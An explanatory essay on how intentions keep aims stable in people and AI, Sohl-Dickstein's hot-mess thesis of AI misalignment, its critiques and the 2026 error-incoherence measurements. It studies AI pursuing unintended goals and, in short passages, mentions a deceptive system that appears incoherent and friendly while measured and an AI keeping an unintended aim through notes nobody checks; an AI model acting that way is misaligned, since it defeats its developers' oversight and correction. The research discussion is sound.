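In his influential book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions hold people to a course of action more firmly than desires do. A person weighs a desire against other considerations each time she decides, but once she forms an intention, she treats the question as settled and does not normally reopen it without a good reason. For example, a teacher who decides at 30 to become a doctor stops reconsidering her choice of career every morning and works out how to get the chemistry qualification she lacks. She turns down a job abroad because it would clash with the chemistry course. Her plan can be partial, with the choice of a specialty left for later. Bratman argued that people need such plans because they have limited time to deliberate and must coordinate with other people and with their own future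 choices.

Her judgments can then vary widely without changing her aim. She might rate medicine far above teaching after a good day on the wards and below it after a night shift. If she chose her career afresh each day, one bad morning could lead her to quit medicine. Because she has already decided, her mood affects how she would answer a survey but seldom whether she turns up. An intention can even guide someone who has no clear preference. If she had rated medicine and law equally and tossed a coin, she might still have spent the next six years on whichever came up.

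Written plans help because they do not depend on memory or mood. Ameriks and colleagues found that differences in people's planning abilities explain important differences in wealth, which gives some indirect support for the value of planning. Choi and colleagues discuss this work in a study of consistency described below.

Habits are learned shortcuts that can keep a person working toward a long-term aim with very little thought, and they make use of context dependence. The college students Mischel studied varied in conscientiousness from one kind of situation to another, but each was fairly stable over time within the same kind. A student who works well in the library and badly in her room can therefore become a reliable worker by going to the library every morning.

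Quick, clear feedback corrects some inconsistencies. In one experiment that Arkes and colleagues review, traders exploited people's preference reversals over repeated rounds. The reversal rate started at 33 percent, halved after three rounds and was below 5 percent after the ninth. In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three exploitative trades. People pursuing long-term aims rarely get such feedback. The teacher may not find out for ten years whether medicine suited her, and she will not get many attempts.

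Institutions make up for some of this. A medical school orders the courses, sets deadlines and examines students every year, so a student does not have to keep the whole plan in her head. Her family and the other students will also notice if she stops attending. Institutions can also make judgments more consistent. Arkes and colleagues argue that courts should hear DNA evidence in the same transparent format every time, so that two defendants facing the same evidence have a better chance of equal treatment.

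### When resolutions fail

The same person who completes a medical degree may resolve every January to take up running and give up every February. One standard explanation, hyperbolic discounting, holds that people divide the value of a future reward by an amount that grows with the delay. Suppose a man values an evening on the sofa at 6 and the benefit of a run, which he feels two days afterwards, at 10. He divides each value by one plus the number of days until it arrives:

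| When he decides | Sofa on Friday | Run on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 6 / 6 = 1.00 | 10 / 8 = 1.25 |
| Friday evening | 6 / 1 = 6.00 | 10 / 3 = 3.33 |

On Sunday a man sincerely plans to run on Friday evening. When Friday evening comes he stays in, and the following Sunday he makes the same plan again. If he discounted exponentially, reducing value by a fixed proportion for each day of delay, he would rank running and staying in the same way on both days. His behavior is highly regular and would produce a stable if-then profile, yet it defeats the aim he states every Sunday.

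In Bratman's terms, his intention is not stable enough to last when staying on the sofa seems best. A friend waiting outside his door on Friday might be enough to make him keep it. Intentions can also be too stable, as when someone finishes a degree they stopped wanting years ago because they never reconsidered it.

Institutions can make people's aims less stable as well as more stable. Arkes and colleagues describe a Virginia physician named Merenstein who explained the benefits and harms of a prostate cancer test to a patient. The patient declined the test and later died of the disease. His family sued, and the court found Merenstein's residency program liable for $1 million. Merenstein had aimed to follow the best evidence on his patients' behalf, but the threat of lawsuits eventually led him to give up that aim in practice and recommend the test to all his male patients. In American specialties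 with a high risk of litigation, 93 percent of physicians admit to practicing defensive medicine.

### What inconsistency costs

If contradictory choices regularly ruined people, few inconsistent people would get far with a long project. Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence of such harm and found very little. Among 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, none showed a person being continually exploited. A search on preference reversals found 1,036 articles, but only four tested whether reversals cost people anything. In those four, exploitation quickly reduced either the reversals or their cost. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 specialists for examples of incoherence that made people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and judged only one worth a closer look.

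They acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is no harm. Most researchers never measured it, perhaps because they assumed it was obvious. The experiments on exploitation also provide evidence both for and against harm, since people did lose money, but not for long, because losing it made them more consistent.

Consistent beliefs can also be wrong. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, most of them economists, about the prostate test and checked whether each person's probability estimates agreed with one another and with the medical evidence. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist held the least accurate beliefs. In a separate experiment with more than 800 people, those who violated consistency over time and expected utility theory earned more on average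 than those who did not.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) reached a less comforting result. They gave 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel 25 choices each. Each time, participants divided points between two accounts, X and Y, knowing that only one would count and that both were equally likely to be chosen. The prices of points in the two accounts varied between choices.

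Suppose a participant has a budget of 100, and each point costs 1 in X and 2 in Y. She takes 20 points in X and 40 in Y. When the prices are later swapped, she takes 40 in X and 20 in Y. Each time, her other choice would have cost only 80, leaving 20 to spend on more points. No utility function that favors more points over fewer can produce both choices. The study's consistency index measures how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove every such contradiction. She scores 0.80, compared with 1 for a fully consistent person and an average of 0.881 for the Dutch participants.

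The researchers compared these scores with household wealth, using the score of whoever managed the household's finances. Among households with similar income, education and occupation, an increase of one standard deviation in consistency went with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. For a household with the median wealth of €93,000, that is €14,000 to €18,000 more. The association hardly changed when Choi and colleagues also accounted for attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan. But the experiment did not vary anyone's consistency, and it took place after people had built up most of their wealth. Someone who is careless with numbers may make contradictory choices in an experiment and also overpay for a mortgage, without the first causing the second.

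The index is also a poor measure of whether a person's choices are sensible. A participant who put every point into X throughout would score a perfect 1, even though X was often the worse bargain. When the researchers used a stricter index that penalized such choices, the average score fell to 0.733. The stricter score did not help predict wealth once they had accounted for the ordinary one.

These results can be reconciled with the search for harm from inconsistency, because consistency may be a modest sign of good financial judgment even if individual contradictions do little damage. Neither study tested the most important question here, whether inconsistent people abandon their long-term aims more often.

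### Whether abler people are more consistent

In the Dutch study, people with more education scored 2.6 percentage points higher on consistency than people with less. A subgroup of 467 also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the ball's price. The answer is 5 cents, although 10 cents comes to mind first. Scores on this test correlated with consistency at 0.193, a correlation about as weak as the one Hartshorne and May found between a child's honesty in two situations.

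The link is weaker still for many familiar biases. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many biases, including framing effects, did not correlate with cognitive ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article on work by Stanovich's group, adds that students with higher IQs were no less likely to favor their own side when judging evidence.

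In these experiments, framing effects were largely independent of intelligence when each participant saw only one version of a problem. An able person who sees only one version has no contradiction to notice. Similarly, Filbry and colleagues found that some language models gave far more consistent probabilities when related questions appeared in the same chat. Ability may therefore help people repair contradictions they notice more than it helps them avoid unnoticed ones.

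Results from other measures are mixed. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) notes that scores on tests of rational thinking correlate positively with the ability to solve new problems. *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (Peters and Levin) found a large effect of wording among people who were less comfortable with numbers. But *Memory reflected in our decisions* (Corbin, McElroy and Black, 2010) found pronounced framing effects among people with high working memory and none among those with low working memory. That study had only 86 participants, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

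Overall, more intelligent people seem to be slightly more consistent on some measures and no different on many others. This gives little support to the idea that intelligence makes people less coherent. It is also poor evidence against the hot-mess thesis, because experts ranked humans alongside animals and machines for that thesis, and adults differ from one another in intelligence much less than a person differs from an ant.

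### Which supports an AI system would share

One real case of a doctor who rates her career differently from one day to the next, yet practices for forty years, is enough to show that shifting judgments do not rule out a lasting aim. It does not show how common this combination is, and the careers that come to mind are mostly the ones that lasted. It also does not show that an AI system would do the same, because the doctor had a good deal of help.

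A language model has less to keep its aims stable than a person does. Its weights do not change when it makes a decision, so an intention it forms in one conversation is gone in the next unless something records it. Developers can compensate by giving it a file of notes or repeating its instructions at the start of every session. The charity's assistant may keep to its £50,000 limit mainly because the figure is in its instructions and the treasurer checks the accounts. Such records do not always keep an agent on course. In the simulated hedge fund, agents inherited the drift of a weaker predecessor. A model does have some advantages over a person, since it does not get tired, can reread its notes word for word, and starts each new session from exactly the same weights.

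These supports are less help to someone whose aim other people would oppose. The teacher's medical school and family want her to qualify. An accountant who plans to embezzle money over ten years gets no such help, because she cannot put the plan in a shared calendar and her colleagues would stop her if they noticed it. Some embezzlers keep going for years, but they carry the plan in a memory that no one else can read. An AI system with an aim that its developers did not intend would be in a similar position to the accountant as long as people read its records and corrected its behavior. Its weights would have to produce the same aim in each session, or it would need to leave itself notes that nobody checked.

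## The hot-mess thesis

People are the most intelligent creatures we know of, and they contradict themselves, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. In a 2023 essay, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein took this as a reason to doubt that a superintelligent AI, one much more intelligent than any person or institution, would pursue a wrong goal to the point of catastrophe. His argument has three premises, although he treats the third mainly as something that might turn out to be false:

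1. Need for supercoherence: a superintelligent AI would take over the world for the sake of a wrong goal only if it were supercoherent, meaning that it behaved much more coherently than any human or human institution.
2. Downward trend: among existing animals, people, organizations and machine learning models, the more intelligent an entity is, the less coherently it tends to behave.
3. Extrapolation: the trend will continue in AI systems more intelligent than any of these.

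If all three are true, superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal is unlikely. Sohl-Dickstein expects AI systems to go wrong mostly by doing things that serve no consistent goal, and he compares the resulting harm to industrial accidents or misinformation. Hägele and colleagues later gave the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Sohl-Dickstein thinks such failures are less likely to surprise us, because an incoherent system would misbehave visibly throughout its development, whereas a supercoherent one might seem cooperative until its goal diverged from ours. He still thinks alignment work is important, but he finds several other ways AI could end humanity, such as a world war fought with AI weapons, at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence.

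### Why intelligence might reduce coherence

His first reason for expecting the downward trend is that people sabotage themselves. He adds that smarter people are not clearly more consistent, which fits the weak and mixed results that psychologists have found. His second reason is that when a language model does something unexpected, its behavior is badly thought out and depends on small details of the prompt's wording, the sampling method or the random seed. The model is almost never pursuing a clear goal of its own in place of its instructions. His third reason is that requiring everything a system does to serve one goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as the system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex.

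Sohl-Dickstein argues that training a model to optimize a well-defined objective doesn't mean the model will end up pursuing it, because people mostly use trained models in situations where the training objective no longer applies. Predicting the next word of a web page, for instance, is unlike almost everything users ask a language model to do. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, the objective also usually shifts during training, because the algorithms reuse old data and often train several interacting models at once.

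The argument from complexity is the weakest of the three. It shows that coherence is unlikely to arise by chance, but developers do not leave it to chance. Hägele and colleagues strengthen the argument by pointing out that systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which roughly means that a system picked at random would almost certainly not optimize a fixed objective. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of their paper, quotes a reply its author obtained from the language model Claude Opus 4.5, which is that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, and training produces them anyway.

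### The survey

Since neither intelligence nor coherence has an agreed measure, Sohl-Dickstein collected people's judgments of both. He recruited 14 scientists he knew, who all had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them each listed entities from one category (machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people or human institutions). The lists came to 60 entities, including an oak tree, an ant, GPT-3 and the US Congress. Five subjects, one of whom had written the list of organisms, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence.

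The subjects who ranked intelligence had to judge an entity's capability and ignore, as far as they could, how effectively it used that capability. Those who ranked coherence received one question in three phrasings, which Sohl-Dickstein hoped would make it less ambiguous:

- how well the entity's behavior can be explained as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function"
- how well its behavior is aligned with "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"
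- to what degree it is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"

For machine learning models, they were to consider behavior on the tasks people use the models for, not during training. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the subjects his hypothesis, and he gave each of them the entities in a random order. No subject ranked both qualities, so none could adjust one ranking to fit the other.

He averaged the ranks and found that the more intelligent one group considered an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it. This held within each of three categories: living creatures (including people), organizations and machine learning models. The subjects considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. He warns that comparisons between categories are especially doubtful, since at least one subject ranked every organization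 as more intelligent than every individual human for lack of a better way to compare them.

The subjects largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the trend was larger than the error bars but concedes that the disagreement should make us suspicious about what the coherence question measured. He calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, because it collected subjective judgments from a small group with similar backgrounds.

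### What the raters were judging

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein himself raises the possibility that crows are just as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions. We can explain most of the little that a sea anemone does, while a crow does a great deal, some of it for reasons observers can't work out. His critics think this explanation is probably right. In the essay's LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagines an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever even when it is dry, but it may still seem more coherent than a rat because a simpler description covers everything it does.

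The wording of the question makes this mistake more likely. Every behavior fits some utility function, so subjects who took the first phrasing literally would have had no basis for ranking one entity above another. They would have had to judge something else, and a natural choice is how simple a goal could explain the behavior, a standard by which a ball rolling downhill would rank very high.

The phrasings also describe different properties. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* observes that the first two suggest an agent that wants one fairly specific thing, while the third concerns whether the agent's parts work against each other. For example, a retired engineer might restore boats, sit on a school board and learn Portuguese. No single goal explains her week, but none of her projects gets in the way of the others. A novelist might care only about finishing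 his book, yet constantly undermine that goal by burning every draft. A subject could reasonably rank either as more coherent.

Averaging the ranks does not correct for subjects judging different things. Suppose three of the six subjects judge simplicity and rank the sea anemone 5th and the crow 45th, while the other three judge self-sabotage and rank both 30th. The averages are 17.5 and 37.5. The gap of 20 places is more than twice its standard error, even though the subjects who judged self-sabotage saw no difference between the two animals. The problem remained when Hägele and colleagues reprinted the survey in 2026. They reversed the ranks and labeled them "error-incoherence", although nobody had asked the subjects how much an entity's errors vary. In a reply to the critique, one of the team later accepted that the paper's use of the word "coherence" had confused readers.

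The intelligence rankings also have problems, despite the agreement. According to a commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, only two of the five subjects ranked GPT-3 above an oak tree. This casts doubt on comparisons between models and living things, though not necessarily on the trend among the models. Sohl-Dickstein plotted humans and animals together, and the same commenter found little support for the thesis among the humans alone. The list of people was also a poor test because it ranged only from roughly average to high intelligence. The subject who wrote it was uncomfortable naming anyone unusually stupid.

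For organizations, the trend could come entirely from how the list was made. Another commenter points out that people list organizations they have heard of, and that both intelligence and coherence help an organization become well known. Suppose there are 400 organizations, 100 with each combination of the two qualities, so the qualities are unrelated. The 100 that are neither intelligent nor coherent never become famous. Among the 300 that remain, half of the intelligent ones are coherent, compared with all of the unintelligent ones. Anyone who studied only these 300 would conclude that intelligence reduces coherence.

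### Simple creatures in experiments

Choice experiments can test whether simpler creatures are more coherent without relying on people's impressions of animals. If they are, their choices should be more consistent than ours. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued that this is the case, and that the complexity of human thought makes our choices less consistent. Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, discusses one of the findings behind this view. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Chimpanzees playing a version of the game accepted almost any offer above zero, as a simple maximizer would, whereas people often refuse low offers because they consider them unfair.

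Refusing an offer of £1 out of £10 is inconsistent only if the person wants nothing but money. If she also wants to be treated fairly, she has given up £1 for something she values more. The chimpanzees may have had an aim that was easier for the experimenters to write down than hers.

Zilhão also rejects the claim that animals are generally consistent, citing studies in which their preferences were not. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes how a slime mould, which has no brain, changes its preference between two foods when experimenters add a third, worse food that should make no difference. *Decision-making without a brain* notes that people, starlings, honeybees and grey jays make the same kind of mistake. Colonies of one genus of ants avoid it in some situations. These experiments cover only a few species and test only for preference incoherence, so they do not rule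 out a weaker trend. They do show that a very simple creature can choose inconsistently, which the rankings would not lead one to expect.

### From animals and firms to trained models

Even if the downward trend is real, its causes might not apply to AI. A company with ten employees can pursue one goal more easily than one with a hundred thousand, because every new employee brings their own aims, but a language model does not grow by hiring. A reader of *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a summary of the essay, argues more generally that AI systems come about very differently from people and animals, so a trend among people and animals is weak evidence about AI.

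Sohl-Dickstein partly concedes this point. His subjects considered living creatures more coherent than equally intelligent models, and he suggests this is because evolution preserves an increase in intelligence only if the animal uses it to survive and reproduce. He adds that evolution does not always favor coherence, citing peacocks' tails, which help individual males compete for mates at the expense of the species. But if the process that produces an entity can make it more coherent at a given level of intelligence, then what developers select for matters a great deal. They mostly want systems that complete tasks, and a system that keeps undoing its own work will sell badly.

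The trend might also reverse at some point. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behavior and make it more coherent, as people perhaps do when they found an organization with a mission. One of the LessWrong commenters expects this to happen at some level of intelligence above the human average, but admits that no experiment possible today could test the idea. Sohl-Dickstein criticizes beliefs of this kind in his essay. He did his PhD in computational neuroscience, where he remembers clever theories of the brain contradicting one another for years because the data were too limited to refute any of them. He wants researchers to stop basing their fears about AI on long written arguments and look for things they can measure. His survey does not settle whether the trend would reverse, however, because it included no superintelligent AI.

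### Whether a dangerous system must be supercoherent

Many critics reject the first premise. One commenter writes that human levels of coherence would be enough for an AI to kill us or "put us in a box", and another is already planning for AI systems about as messy as people. Carlsmith's version of the risk argument likewise requires only that we can usefully predict a system by treating it as a planner. People meet that standard. They build roads and helicopters, and the fate of gorillas depends on them, even though gorillas may well undermine their own goals less often.

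The best-known reply is a parody in the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. An amoeba worries that humans might wipe out its kind while pursuing hygienic food production. It surveys its peers, finds that larger creatures behave less coherently, and concludes that there is little to fear. Yet people kill amoebas all the time by washing their hands or pouring bleach down a drain, and the amoebas' greater coherence does not protect them. The commenter adds that the US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence in Sohl-Dickstein's survey, but its laws still bind him and presumably most people reading the argument.

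The parody is a good objection to the view that incoherent agents are harmless, but Sohl-Dickstein doesn't hold that view, since he expects accidents. It also counts against his claim about which kind of harm to expect. Someone who bleaches a kitchen has an ordinary goal, a clean kitchen, and pursues it competently for ten minutes at the expense of creatures they never think about. This is different from the poetry-reading AI's lapse. Harm of this kind requires a goal that lasts as long as the task, which is much less than supercoherence. Whether serious harm requires even that much consistency is a separate question.

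### Capability times coherence

Sohl-Dickstein anticipates part of this objection. A more intelligent entity, he concedes, may be less coherent and still be better at getting what it wants. He suggests a rough formula:

effective capability = total capability × share of it applied coherently

Suppose one system has a total capability of 100 and applies 30 percent of it coherently, while another has a total capability of 20 and applies 90 percent of it coherently. The first has an effective capability of 30 and the second 18, so the first is more effective even though it wastes 70 percent of its capability. The second would be more effective only if the first's coherent share fell below 18 percent.

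A system with five times the capability of another also has more effective capability, unless its coherent share is less than a fifth of the other's. The downward trend in coherence is therefore reassuring only if coherence falls faster than capability rises. Suppose capability doubles with each generation of models, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800. If the coherent share falls from 30 percent to 24, 19 and 15, effective capability quadruples from 30 to 120. If the share instead falls to 12, 5 and 2 percent, effective capability drops to 16. Both series fit the hot-mess thesis. We cannot tell from the survey which is more accurate, because a ranking shows which of two entities people consider less coherent but not by how much.

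Sohl-Dickstein replies that researchers can and should settle the matter by measuring effective capability directly. Such measurements would help, but they would also make a separate discount for incoherence unnecessary. If a model completes 60 percent of a set of long projects in a test, the failures caused by incoherence are already among the other 40 percent. The LessWrong commenter behind the amoeba parody makes a similar point, asking how anyone would estimate a system's power without already counting its difficulty in being coherent. Another commenter proposes defining "general competence" as intelligence times coherence and substituting it for "intelligence" throughout the classic arguments about AI risk, which the commenter thinks would survive the change. If so, the hot-mess thesis might mean only that dangerous systems arrive later than raw intelligence would suggest.

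The formula treats the incoherent remainder as wasted, but some of it might undo the rest. If 20 of the first system's 70 spare units worked against its aim, its effective capability would fall from 30 to 10, below the second system's 20. This is the self-undermining behavior in the third phrasing of the survey question, and it supports the thesis more than distraction does. The formula also assumes a single aim. A system with 100 units might put 30 into each of three unrelated projects. It would look incoherent to anyone searching for one goal behind its behavior, but it would still outdo the 20-unit system on every project.

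### When intelligence and coherence rise together

Sohl-Dickstein writes that if AI systems start becoming more coherent as they become more intelligent, we should worry more about the frightening kind of misalignment. To avoid relying on people's impressions, he suggests measuring a machine learning model's intelligence by the amount of computation used to train it or by its number of parameters. He suggests measuring its coherence within one kind of task by how little its performance changes when the task is specified slightly differently.

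Suppose three successive models solve 40, 60 and 80 percent of a set of tasks. If rewording a task changes the result in 20, 25 and 30 percent of cases, respectively, the results support the hot-mess thesis, because the models become less consistent as they become more capable. The warning sign would be a fall in inconsistency as capability rises, for example from 20 to 10 to 3 percent.

It would be hard to use as a warning sign, because customers also want an assistant that does the same thing however they phrase a request. The second set of figures would fit equally well whether the system had become better at pursuing its developers' goal or some other goal. The first set would not be entirely reassuring either. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* warns that a deceptive system could look incoherent but friendly for as long as people were measuring it. In 2026, Hägele and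 colleagues measured the variation in models' errors and found that whether it rose or fell with model size depended on the experiment.

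## Error-incoherence in language models

Sohl-Dickstein wanted to replace long arguments about coherence with measurements, and in January 2026 he and four colleagues published some in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The paper also appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. The researchers examined whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way each time. A system that keeps making the same mistake might be pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, but mistakes that change from one attempt to the next are harder to attribute to a goal.

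### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Suppose the charity's assistant forecasts a £500 electricity bill 30 times, and half the forecasts are £510 and half are £530. The average is £520, so the squared bias is 20² = 400. Each forecast is £10 from the average, so the variance is 10² = 100. Adding the two gives an error of 500.

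Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Here the error-incoherence is 100/500, or 0.2. A score of 0 means that the model makes exactly the same error every time, and a score of 1 means that its average answer is correct and all its error comes from variation between runs. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Statisticians usually apply this kind of formula to many models trained in the same way, but Hägele and colleagues apply it to many runs of one trained model.

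For a multiple-choice question, an answer becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. Suppose there are four options and A is correct. The correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0), so the squared distance between them is 1² + 1² = 2. If a model answers A half the time and B half the time, its average answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The squared distance from there to the correct answer is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Each individual answer is also 0.5 from the average, so half of the error is variance. The same arithmetic gives these scores:

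| What the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A 99 percent of the time, otherwise B | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Never A; B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |

The model that is right 99 percent of the time has the highest error-incoherence score in the table, even though it gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails. The model that picks its wrong answers at random scores only 0.33. A rare failure therefore counts as incoherent even if it is identical every time, and this would still be true if B stood for something seriously harmful, such as emptying the charity's bank account.

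When a model has only one wrong answer to each question, error-incoherence is the chance that, after a randomly chosen failure, the model would answer correctly if asked the same question again. For example, two models might each get 99 percent of answers right on a test of 100 questions. Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that always misses the same question and 0.99 for one that misses every question once in a hundred tries. A developer could repair the second model by asking each question several times and taking the most common answer, but this would not help the first.

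Most of the paper's charts use another version of the formula, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The researchers report the same general trends with both versions, but the scores can be very different. With the tiny number that the paper substitutes for zero probabilities, the model that is right half the time scores about 0.95 instead of 0.5. Changes in the score are therefore more informative than any single value.

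### Models and tasks

The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of them write out reasoning before they answer. They worked on four sets of tasks:

- GPQA, a test of difficult scientific reasoning
- MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from which the researchers took 5,700 questions
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems from real software projects, scored by small programs called unit tests that check whether the new code works
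- questions from a collection called Model-Written Evals about matters such as whether the model would accept being shut down or having its objectives changed

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. When they took 100 answers per question from o3-mini on GPQA, the overall estimates of bias and variance settled after about 30 answers, although the estimates for individual questions did not always. A sample this small can easily miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in a hundred runs has only a 26 percent chance of appearing at least once in 30.

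On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from ten different sets of example questions placed before the real one, with three answers for each set. The score for these tests therefore combines variation between samples of the same input with context dependence. A model that always answered A after five of the sets and B after the other five would score 0.5, even though its answer to any given input would never vary. On SWE-bench and the safety questions, the input stayed the same and only the sampling differed.

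The score also depends on how the researchers sample. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.6 and the correct answer, A, a probability of 0.4. If it draws its answers in those proportions, it scores 0.4. If it always chooses the more likely option, B, it scores 0, even though its weights are the same. The researchers reduced one source of unnecessary variation between runs by asking the commercial models for a probability for each option. A model that was unsure between A and B could then split the probability between them in every run instead of picking one at random.

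### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

On every set of tasks, the models made less consistent errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, divided them into equal groups and calculated the error incoherence for each group. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models showed nearly the same levels of incoherence and the same rise at every size, although the larger models got more answers right. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly.

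Some safety questions were open-ended, so there was no correct option to measure bias against. For these, the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. With a few exceptions, they varied more when the reasoning was longer. In a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every sample, but the researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest they saw.

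The trend could have gone in the other direction, although a commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls it trivially obvious, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and that there is no reason to expect more misaligned behavior on them. Mistakes can become more frequent without becoming less consistent. In the table above, the error-incoherence score falls from 0.99 to 0.5 as accuracy falls from 99 percent to 50 percent. A model that has misunderstood a topic can also get every hard question about it wrong in the same way.

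Models usually reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty might explain the result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning. A similar split of the SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave the same result.

This comparison holds the question fixed but leaves another explanation open. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can diverge at more points and make any of them look plausible. Suppose that 9 of 15 short attempts are right and the other 6 all choose B. Of 15 long attempts, 9 are also right, but the other 6 split evenly among B, C and D. Accuracy is 60 percent in both halves, yet the score rises from 0.60 to 0.73. The difference could come from the question and appear with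 any model that attempted it. The paper does not test this explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not explore what causes the trend.

Their experiment with reasoning budgets, which are settings that tell a model how much to reason before answering, gives a better idea of the effect of length. With larger budgets, the models got more answers right on GPQA, and error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. But when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question, error-incoherence rose, and the change was much larger. Unusually long reasoning may be mainly a symptom of an attempt that is going badly.

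The researchers suspect that larger budgets help because models use the extra space to correct mistakes. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. On GPQA, the count had no clear relation to error-incoherence, and on MMLU, errors were less consistent when the model wrote "Wait" more often. So the paper gives good evidence that long attempts tend to go wrong in varied ways, but little evidence that reasoning for longer makes a model less coherent.

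### Averaging several attempts

If errors scatter around the right answer, averaging several attempts should remove most of them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance of the averages was inversely proportional to the number of answers in each group, and the bias stayed the same.

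Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.4, for a score of 0.8. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.1 and the score to 0.5. Averaging 32 cuts the variance to 0.0125 and the score to 0.11. Almost all the remaining error is bias, which averaging more answers would not reduce.

Averaging works well for examination questions, and the charity's assistant can use it on a forecast by drafting the forecast 32 times. It works poorly for actions such as sending a payment, which the assistant can't repeat and average. The researchers point out that real actions are often irreversible and that variance tends to build up over a long task unless something corrects it. Suppose each step of a task adds an independent random error with a variance of 1. After 100 steps the total variance is 100. If the agent halves its accumulated error before every new step, the variance never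 rises above 1.34. An agent steering towards a goal makes corrections of this kind, so it can end up close to the goal without being steady at every step.

### Larger models

The most direct evidence on the hot-mess thesis comes from comparing small and large models on the same questions. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then tested the whole Qwen3 family. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, larger models' errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy.

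Error-incoherence can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.3 on hard questions, and a larger one has 0.1 and 0.2. The total error halves, from 0.6 to 0.3, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67 because squared bias falls by two thirds and variance by only a third. In the Qwen3 results, bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

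Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of the trend on easy questions. The paper assumes there are none. If a few keys are wrong, a model that knows the subject will choose the correct answer and be marked wrong every time. As its real errors become rarer, these false ones will make up a larger share of the total, and the model will appear to fail more consistently.

Appendices repeat the test with two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence trended upwards with size in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3. RobertM, who wrote *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on the other four groups of questions. He thinks the rises for Qwen3 look like noise. He accuses the paper of selective emphasis because its abstract highlights the settings where larger models were more incoherent,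 even though coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments.

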